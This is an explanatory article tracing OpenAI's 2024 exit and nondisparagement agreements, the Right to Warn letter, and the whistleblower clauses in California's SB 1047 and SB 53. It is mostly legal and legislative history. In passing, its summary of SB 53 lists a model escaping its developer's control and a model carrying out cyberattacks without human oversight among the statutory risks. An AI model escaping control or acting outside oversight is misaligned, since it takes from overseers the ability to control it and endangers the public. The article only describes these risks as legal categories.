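# The Right to Warn letter, OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements and California's AI whistleblower law

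## OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter of June 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, had been making departing employees choose between keeping equity they had already earned and being free to criticise the company. California legislators were then working on a bill about the dangers of the most powerful AI models. The dispute gave them a current example of people who might know about such a danger but could lose money by mentioning it.

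On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, usually called the Right to Warn letter. It asked AI companies to accept four principles on employees' freedom to raise concerns about risk. Two bills by the California state senator Scott Wiener dealt with the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

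### What the law already protected

California's general whistleblower law long predates concerns about chatbots. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not forbid employees to report certain things and may not punish them for doing so. Whether a report counts as a protected disclosure depends on what the employee reports and who receives it.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The recipient must be a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts. Journalists, outside researchers and the general public are not eligible recipients.

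Within those limits the protection is fairly strong. It covers employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and those whom the employer only suspects of planning a report. An employer who retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee, and a court can add attorney's fees. But there is a large exception, because the section does not stop an employer from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

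Suppose that in June 2024 an engineer at an AI company was convinced that a new model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and that managers had cut the testing short to meet a launch date. No statute required the company to run those tests or forbade it to launch without them. Even with good reason to believe the model was dangerous, the engineer would have had no particular reason to believe the company was breaking the law, so section 1102.5 would not have prohibited a manager from firing the engineer for telling the attorney general.

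*Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's model workplace notice, includes unsafe working conditions among the things an employee may report, but only those that affect employee health and safety in the employee's own workplace. This would not cover an engineer who warns that a model endangers people outside the office. A good lawyer might sometimes find an offence connected to the danger, such as a false statement to investors about testing, but the engineer's job would then depend on whether the company had happened to break some unrelated law. The Legislature has never closed this gap in the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5*, and the text in force in 2026 was last amended in January 2024.

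### The exit agreements

Section 1102.5 deals with reports to the authorities and inside the firm, whereas OpenAI's contracts covered what former employees might tell anyone. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on 17 May, described the contracts in the week when two leaders of the company's safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. Leike, whose first public explanation was only "I resigned," ran the "superalignment" team with him.

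The exit agreement contained a nondisclosure agreement (a promise to keep confidential information secret) and a lifelong nondisparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company, even with information that is true or already public). The exit agreement also barred signers from acknowledging that it existed, which helps to explain how the practice went on for years without outsiders hearing of it.

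Employees who refused to sign the exit agreement, or who signed and later violated it, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company's value that they had already earned. At OpenAI this equity was often most of a person's expected pay and could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an employee who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, left without signing and publicly confirmed that he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum.

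Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed how the company got employees to sign. A termination letter told employees with vested equity that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it. In two cases that Piper reviewed, however, the papers expired after seven days, so the employees had a week to find a lawyer and make a decision about millions of dollars. A company representative told one employee who asked for another week that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who wanted two more weeks, got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". The company offered nothing new in exchange for the promise of silence, and employees who signed only kept the equity they already had.

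Most former employees gave in. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his equity and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. OpenAI is a private company, so current and former employees cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, which is a sale the company arranges. Equity that can never be sold is worth very little, but a company that blocks its sale can still truthfully say it has not taken any equity back.

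Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 18 May, the day after the first report. He wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that the company would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, said it genuinely embarrassed him, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

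The leaked papers make Altman's claim that he did not know about the provision hard to accept as it stands. On 10 April 2023 he had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Under these documents, former employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days, and the company could decide who took part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, but Kwon had signed a termination letter that contained the threat. Altman may have signed the incorporation documents without reading them, so none of this proves that he knew.

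The threat of losing equity could keep former employees silent even if OpenAI never carried it out, so whether the company ever cancelled anyone's equity matters less than it seems. If Altman's account is right, Kokotajlo gave up his equity believing it was gone, and the others kept silent to avoid a penalty that the company never imposed.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI announced that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and on 23 May it wrote to former employees to release them from theirs. *OpenAI Fallout*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes CNBC's account of the memo, in which OpenAI said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. The release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, where the company had also promised not to criticise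 the employee.

OpenAI's later statements did not always include the exception. Kwon included it in a letter to five US senators at the end of July, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes company spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying a day later that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees". On tender offers, the company told Piper only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

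### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The withdrawal did not settle whether the old contracts had been legal. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, to press their recently filed complaint. The Washington Post published the letter on 13 July.

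The whistleblowers had a stronger case under federal law than under California law. An SEC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from impeding a person from talking directly to SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed four breaches in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024): the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC; employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities; they had to keep the agreements themselves confidential; and they had to waive the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The firm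 wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make the company tell past and present staff about their rights.

Altman's defence that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity would not have helped much with the SEC. As Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, pointed out, the SEC treats restrictive wording in an agreement as a violation even if the employer never acts on it. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for barring employees from giving confidential information to third parties, with no exception for SEC whistleblowers.

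Like section 1102.5, the SEC's rule leaves a gap for someone worried about a dangerous model, because it protects only conversations about violations of securities law. The lawyers tried to widen the rule by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order, which they read as making every federal agency responsible for mitigating the risks of AI. That argument is a stretch, because telling agencies to look out for a danger does not make the danger a securities violation.

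The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint, and there has been no public sign that it acted on one. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that OpenAI had already removed the nondisparagement terms. The complaint drew the attention of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, the number of times employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations. Grassley's staff had asked for records twice in July, but OpenAI had not yet provided them.

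Grassley's letter also cited the Right to Warn letter, which it described as a demand that AI companies exempt employees from their nondisclosure agreements, though the signatories had asked for something narrower.

### The letter and its four principles

Thirteen current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, also signed. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Saunders traced its four principles to OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements and the firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Business Insider's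 *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

The signatories argue that AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. They say the companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, none to share it with anyone else, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. As long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable". But confidentiality agreements allow those people to raise concerns only with the company that may be the problem. The usual whistleblower protections do not help, because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

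The signatories were right on that last point, at least about California, as the text of section 1102.5 shows. Their claim about insiders is harder to judge. The letter describes no incident, names no model and gives no example of a warning that managers ignored. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised this omission in its title. One answer is that people under confidentiality agreements can hardly publish the details, which was the signatories' complaint. That is fair, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a warning was suppressed or never existed. The letter is best read as an argument for safe ways to report danger, since it offers no evidence of any particular danger.

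The letter's first principle responds directly to the exit agreements. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits criticism over risk, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers barring someone from tender offers as well as cancelling the benefit outright. The principle has no exception for mutual agreements. It covers only criticism over risk, so a company could still hold former employees to a promise not to disparage its products or managers on other grounds.

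Under the second principle, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. *Verifiably* means that employees should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace them. The signatories did not suggest an organisation for this role. Such an organisation would have been a new kind of recipient in California, where section 1102.5 covers disclosures to agencies and people inside the firm.

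Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with the board, regulators or the independent organisation, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". OpenAI's stated policy covered only part of this. Bourgeois described it as protecting the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency, which includes regulators but not the public or the outside experts.

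Disclosure to outside experts became an issue in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Even a company that had accepted the third principle could have disputed whether it covered these researchers, because that would depend on whether they had shared trade secrets.

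The fourth and boldest principle would commit a company not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The letter says that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company could therefore keep most disclosures out of the press by creating a process that its employees trusted.

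An employer's natural objection is that at an AI company, the same document often contains both trade secrets and evidence of danger. A test result that shows how much a model helps with weapons also shows competitors what the model can do, and an account of why a safeguard failed reveals how the safeguard works. The fourth principle, unlike the third, has no clause protecting trade secrets. It also leaves open who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed. An employee with that power could mistakenly publish the company's most valuable secrets, while a company with it could make the principle useless by always declaring its own process adequate.

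Existing law favored the employer. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers only when they report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Neither law protected an employee who published confidential evidence of a legal but dangerous project. The signatories addressed all four principles to the companies as voluntary commitments and did not ask any legislature to change the law. The staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee brought the letter into California lawmaking by quoting it at the start of their analysis of SB 1047.

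## SB 1047 and the use made of the letter in 2024

SB 1047 would have required companies that train the largest AI models to write and follow a safety protocol, assess before release whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and stay able to shut down the copies they controlled. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, also lists annual audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. The attorney general would have enforced the rules in court.

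Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, three months before Piper's first report on OpenAI. By his account it protected whistleblowers from the start, so the letter cannot have inspired that part. But the protection was narrow at first and became much broader between June and August.

### The clause before the letter

The earliest full description of the bill's whistleblower clause is in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote for a hearing on 2 April. Under the clause, a developer could not stop an employee from giving information to the attorney general, or retaliate afterwards, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the information showed that the developer was breaking the bill's rules. Developers had to tell everyone working on the relevant models about these rights. The attorney general could publish a complaint, or a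 summary of one, if that would serve the public interest. The staff's summary of the clause mentions employees but not contractors.

SB 1047's whistleblower clause would have added little to existing law. Section 1102.5 already protects an employee who reports a violation of a state statute to a government agency, and SB 1047 would have been a state statute. For the engineer whose managers cut a safety test short to meet a launch date, the bill's testing rules would have helped far more than its whistleblower clause, because they would have made an otherwise legal shortcut a violation that the engineer could report under section 1102.5's protection.

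But the rules applied only to very large models. In April the main test was whether training a model had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, and by June the training also had to cost more than $100 million. Assembly staff estimated that that computing threshold was roughly ten times what any model then in existence had used. The clause would not have covered an OpenAI employee's concerns about a product already on the market.

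### The letter in the June analysis

The letter came out on 4 June, and the bill had its first Assembly hearing two weeks later. The staff report for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), begins with three paragraphs copied from the letter. The staff misdated the letter to 2 June and attributed it only to current and former OpenAI employees, leaving out the two signatories from Google DeepMind.

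The letter's signatories wanted companies to let employees speak, but the staff used it as an argument for making companies test their models and report to the state. They described its four principles only as "various principles of openness and transparency" and picked out the complaint that AI companies have "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The bill, they wrote, "seeks to strengthen those obligations". They did not connect the letter with the whistleblower clause or mention OpenAI's exit agreements.

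They later borrowed the Right to Warn letter's most alarming phrase, about a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction", to describe the danger that the bill would guard against. They also quoted two older open letters, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction, which Altman had signed. They gave the Right to Warn letter, the newest of the three, the most prominent place, but they cited all three to show that people who knew the technology well were frightened of it.

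The whistleblower clause itself had not changed. The staff's June description of it matches the Senate committee's April description word for word. It covered employees who told the attorney general about violations of the bill, and it did not mention contractors.

Other amendments at this stage gave employees more to report, though nobody presented them that way. The committee removed an exemption that had let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Under the earlier text, developers also had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting a dictionary, the staff concluded that this arguably required a company only to try its best not to release the model, and they replaced it with a plain prohibition. An employee who knew of such a release could then have reported a clear violation.

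The most important line for whistleblowers comes near the end, in a list of six matters on which Wiener had agreed to keep working. The second is "Expanding whistleblower protections in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee." The staff gave no reason for it. The promise appears two weeks after the letter, in a document that opens with the letter, but it could easily have come out of the ordinary committee process rather than the letter's influence. The Judiciary Committee was already due to hear the bill next, and Wiener also agreed to rework the bill's enforcement rules with it.

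### Two hearings with little to say about whistleblowers

The hearing on 18 June does not settle the matter. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener told members that the whistleblower protections had "been in the bill since the very beginning" and that he was working with the Judiciary Committee on "some refinements", a more modest description than the staff's "expanding". No one at the hearing mentioned the letter or the exit agreements.

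Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, defended the bill at some length, discussing the kinds of harm it covered, the burden of risk assessments, the position of open-source developers and the European Union's stricter rules. She did not explain why whistleblowers needed more protection. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, said that trust in the largest AI companies was crumbling. This was the closest anyone came to alluding to that spring's news from OpenAI, but she named no company.

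One explanation is that nobody was attacking the whistleblower clause. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the size threshold, the shutdown requirement, the penalties and developers' liability for what other people do with their models, but not to the whistleblower protections. The main witnesses had two minutes each, so supporters had good reason to use their time on the disputed parts of the bill.

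The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener began by accepting amendments on whistleblower protections and enforcement that he had worked out with the committee. Nobody asked what the whistleblower amendments did. The discussion was about lawsuits, open-source models and whether researchers would leave California, and again no one mentioned the letter or the exit agreements.

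The closest anyone came was in an exchange about voluntary promises. Assembly Member Damon Connolly asked the bill's opponents whether the state should rely on such promises where catastrophic harm was possible. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, argued that it should not. He cited the departure of safety staff from OpenAI as evidence that companies might drop their safety work. The departures were connected to the exit agreements, but Hendrycks did not ask what the departing staff were free to say.

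### The clause as passed

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. By then the clause was several times as long and went beyond section 1102.5. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), employees could still report a developer for breaking the bill's safety rules. They could also report that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure.

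This change comes closest to the letter. The final clause would have closed the gap in existing law that the signatories had complained about, but only for the gravest risks. It covered models too small to fall under the rest of the bill, as long as the whistleblower's employer also developed a large one. It did not cover the signatories' other worries, such as misinformation and deepening inequality.

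The clause also covered more people. "Employee" now included corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. This matters because AI companies often bring in outside specialists to test models for dangerous abilities. These testers may know more about a particular danger than most of the permanent staff, and a company can end a contract more easily than it can fire an employee.

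Whistleblowers could go to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, as well as to the attorney general. A developer could not use employment terms to prevent this, and a person who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an order to stop it. The two officials could still publish complaints, but only after removing confidential material.

The bill also required developers to set up an internal process for anonymous reports, open to contractors, and to give each person who used it a monthly update on the investigation. Directors and officers who were not implicated would see the reports at least once a quarter. This process resembles the letter's second principle, but it sent reports only to the company itself, and the developer did not have to show employees that their reports could not be traced to them.

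The final clause would have done much less about OpenAI's exit agreements. It barred a company from using employment terms to stop people from disclosing information to two state officials, but it did not forbid nondisparagement agreements. Its definition of "employee" also did not list former employees, whom the exit agreements bound. If SB 1047 had been law when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he would still have had to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise the company in public.

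| | April and 18 June 2024 | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was protected | Employees | Employees, corporate officers, and certain contractors and unpaid advisers |
| What they could report | Violations of the bill | Violations of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even without a violation |
| To whom | The attorney general | The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner |
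| Internal anonymous process | Not in the committees' summaries | Required, and open to contractors |

### The employees and the companies

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. In a letter to Wiener, Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. The reply was rhetorical, but Kwon had indeed not criticised the whistleblower clause.

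William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, answered OpenAI the next day with an open letter. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly, and that Altman had called for regulation for years but opposed it once there was an actual bill. They also used OpenAI's treatment of departing staff as an argument for SB 1047, citing the exit agreements, which nobody had mentioned at either Assembly hearing.

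They approved of limiting the clause to disclosures made to officials, though eleven weeks earlier both men had signed a letter that also asked for freedom to go to the public. There is a sensible case for the narrower rule. It largely avoids the conflict with trade secrets, because an official can read a test result without showing it to competitors, and a legislature is much more likely to accept it.

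The drawback is that the outcome depends on the official who receives the warning. At the July hearing Wiener had reassured a sceptical member that the attorney general "does not have the capacity to run around suing everyone" and would act only in extreme cases. That would comfort a developer more than an employee with a warning. If neither the attorney general nor the Labor Commissioner acted, the bill would not have protected an employee who took the matter to the press.

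On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could reasonably test for these risks and guard against them. Far more people signed than the thirteen in June, which is good evidence that worry about the technology extended well beyond a few unhappy people at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of support for the whistleblower clause, because the signatories based their case on testing and safeguards.

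On whistleblowing, OpenAI pointed to its existing policy on reports to government. If the policy worked as the company described it, the bill's whistleblower clause would have required OpenAI to change very little. Employees would still have gained something, because a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, as OpenAI had just done with its exit papers, and a policy does not give anyone the right to ask a court for help. Meta, Google and Microsoft said almost nothing about the clause. They may have had no objection to it, or they may have seen no advantage in publicly opposing whistleblowers when other parts of the bill were easier to criticize.

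### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes Newsom agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. But he objected that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

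In the rest of his message, Newsom mainly objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that choosing them by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

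Newsom did not mention whistleblowers when he vetoed SB 1047. His main objection hardly applies to the whistleblower provisions, which by then let employees of large developers report dangerous models of any size. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024) describes the result correctly, but its title could suggest that he had considered the protections and decided against them. A California governor can strike out individual spending items but otherwise has to accept or reject a bill as a whole, so vetoing the bill also meant rejecting the protections.

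The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not. Wiener had told the July hearing that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

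## SB 53 from whistleblower bill to law in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. He left out the safety tests, audits and shutdown requirement that companies had fought in 2024. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), the early bill combined protections for employees who disclosed the risks of AI with initial planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Wiener linked the two by arguing that innovation needs people with "the resources they need and the freedom to speak their minds".

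### The sponsors' argument in April

The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed the bill for a hearing on 8 April. Under the whistleblower clause, an employee could tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk", or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about managing one. A critical risk was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways the bill listed, such as by a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. As in the final version of SB 1047, the employee did not need to believe that anyone had broken the law.

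Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047. The sponsors wrote that AI researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know that a product is dangerous, but that companies commonly use nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements that limit "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law". Such an agreement can stop an employee from taking a safety concern to the government. The sponsors also pointed to a gap in existing law. In an older industry, a serious hazard probably breaks some rule, so the law protects an employee who reports it. AI is nearly unregulated, so dangerous conduct may be legal and an employee who reports it may not be protected.

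If a contract forbids every disclosure that the law does not protect, and the law protects only reports of illegal conduct, an employee who reports a danger that involves no illegal conduct breaks the contract and risks being fired. A statute that protects reports of danger addresses both problems, because it also limits what the contract can forbid.

The sponsors gave no example of an employee silenced by a contract. They wrote about what companies do "in general", although OpenAI, the best-known case, had dropped nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers almost a year earlier. They mentioned OpenAI only once, and favourably, listing it with Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft as companies that already had an internal process for raising concerns. They argued that requiring such a process would "codify what is an emerging industry norm". Neither the sponsors nor the committee's staff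 mentioned the Right to Warn letter or OpenAI's exit agreements.

The staff's argument for the bill was similar to the letter's. Without citing a source, they wrote that governments usually lack the expertise to judge AI systems without inside information, and that whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense" when a company puts growth or profit ahead of public welfare.

The clause that the staff described barred a developer from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to prevent disclosures, but it did not mention contracts. By July the text also barred developers from using contracts this way, and a separate sentence prohibited any contract that would prevent a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. Of the changes made during 2025, this was the most directly relevant to agreements like OpenAI's.

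The committee received no timely opposition and passed the bill 13–0. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the committee also recommended the bill for the consent calendar, which is for measures that nobody expects to debate. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May.

### The working group and the July expansion

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to report on how California should regulate the most powerful models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025.

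Wiener then greatly expanded SB 53. On 1 July the Assembly Judiciary Committee (2025) passed it 12–0, still under its old title, "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". A week later Wiener added the transparency duties. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July, attributes the new provisions to the working group's recommendations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

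An analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the working group on whistleblowers. The group wrote that many existing protections cover only violations of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create an obvious risk and still break no law. Policymakers therefore "may consider protections that cover a broader range" of activities, perhaps borrowing cybersecurity's idea of good-faith reporting. The Right to Warn signatories had made the same complaint about existing law, but the quoted passage does not mention them or any company.

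The report also changed how the sponsors argued for the bill. In their July letter, they no longer mentioned nondisclosure or nondisparagement agreements, the problem closest to the OpenAI dispute. Instead, they defended the whistleblower clause by citing the working group's passage, and wrote that the report "recommends" stronger protections, which is firmer than the report's "may consider". Citing the report made political sense, since Newsom had commissioned it and would decide whether to sign the bill.

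The committee's staff did not mention the letter or the exit agreements in their July or September analysis. For examples of companies hiding what they knew, they used the working group's cases from the tobacco and energy industries. Both analyses name Daniel Kokotajlo, but only as a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, in a footnote on when AI might match human abilities. The AI Futures Project, which he leads, is on both lists of the bill's supporters.

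The staff's silence is weaker evidence than it might seem, because their analysis of more than 50 pages gave the whistleblower provisions only a few sentences. They noted that the Assembly Judiciary Committee was responsible for those provisions and had already analysed them.

Unlike the April version, the larger bill attracted opposition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. They objected mostly to the new transparency duties, but they now criticised the whistleblower clause too. The Privacy Committee passed the bill 10–0.

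### The September amendments

Over the summer Wiener negotiated with company representatives and Newsom's administration, and in early September he amended the bill so heavily on the Assembly floor that it had to return to the Privacy Committee. In an analysis for the hearing on 11 September, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) likewise attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

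| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100, cut to more than 50 in committee | More than 50 |
| Who was protected | Employees | Anyone performing services for the developer, including corporate officers | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Contractors | Not in the committee's summary | Included if they worked on catastrophic risk | Removed |
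| Danger an employee could report | A critical risk | A catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" |

The lower casualty threshold helped whistleblowers by letting them report somewhat smaller disasters. The committee and Wiener agreed on it in July, along with other amendments, and the staff gave no reason for the change.

The July text had protected freelancers, unpaid advisers and people supplied by labour contractors if they worked on catastrophic risk. A separate provision protected outside organisations that provided services related to that risk, along with their employees. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to defining contractors as employees, because this could cause "misclassification" later. They presumably feared that a contractor might use the definition to claim an employee's other rights. They suggested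 that the bill instead protect a "covered person", a term that would include both employees and contractors.

Wiener instead removed contractors altogether, which went further than that objection required. The companies may have asked for more in private, but the staff explained the change only by referring generally to opposition. The staff wrote that, as a result, the clause would not protect outside auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by trying to make it do harm).

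The new limit on which employees qualified probably excluded many more people, though the staff did not highlight it in their list of cuts. The July definition began with any "person who performs services for an employer". The trade associations seem to have thought it covered only corporate officers and people working on the gravest risks, but they still complained that it could include anyone who worked on testing or "trust and safety". They warned that such a large group might abuse the protection and damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. The September text protected only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained a model and heard from a colleague that it had failed a weapons test might not qualify.

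Such an engineer could still report a violation of SB 53's other rules under section 1102.5. The limit therefore matters most when a company does something dangerous but legal, which was the situation the sponsors wanted the bill to address. Contractors lost more, because section 1102.5 protects only employees.

The stricter test of danger also followed industry complaints. In July the Chamber of Progress had argued that the definition of catastrophic risk left too much to the "subjective interpretation" of whistleblowers and regulators. The trade associations still objected to the new wording in September, writing that "specific and substantial danger" was itself subjective and that researchers trying new things often disagree about what is risky. They wanted a clear standard and thought existing law already provided one by protecting reports of illegal acts. They argued that California's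 whistleblower protections were strong and already covered AI, so the state should not rewrite them for a single industry.

They had a reasonable point about clarity, since two competent researchers can disagree about whether the same test result shows a danger, while it is usually easier to tell whether a company has missed a filing deadline. But their claim that existing law was enough does not answer the sponsors' point about dangers that are legal. The two laws they cited do not help their case much either. Labor Code section 6310 concerns unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly protects people who report fraud against investors. They said Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but that phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants.

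Other changes to the definition of catastrophic risk narrowed what an employee could report. The July text covered models that could "assist in a cyberattack", and it covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The trade associations objected to both provisions, and Wiener removed them. In the September text, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An employee who feared that a model would help human hackers shut down an electricity grid would have trouble showing that this risk met the definition.

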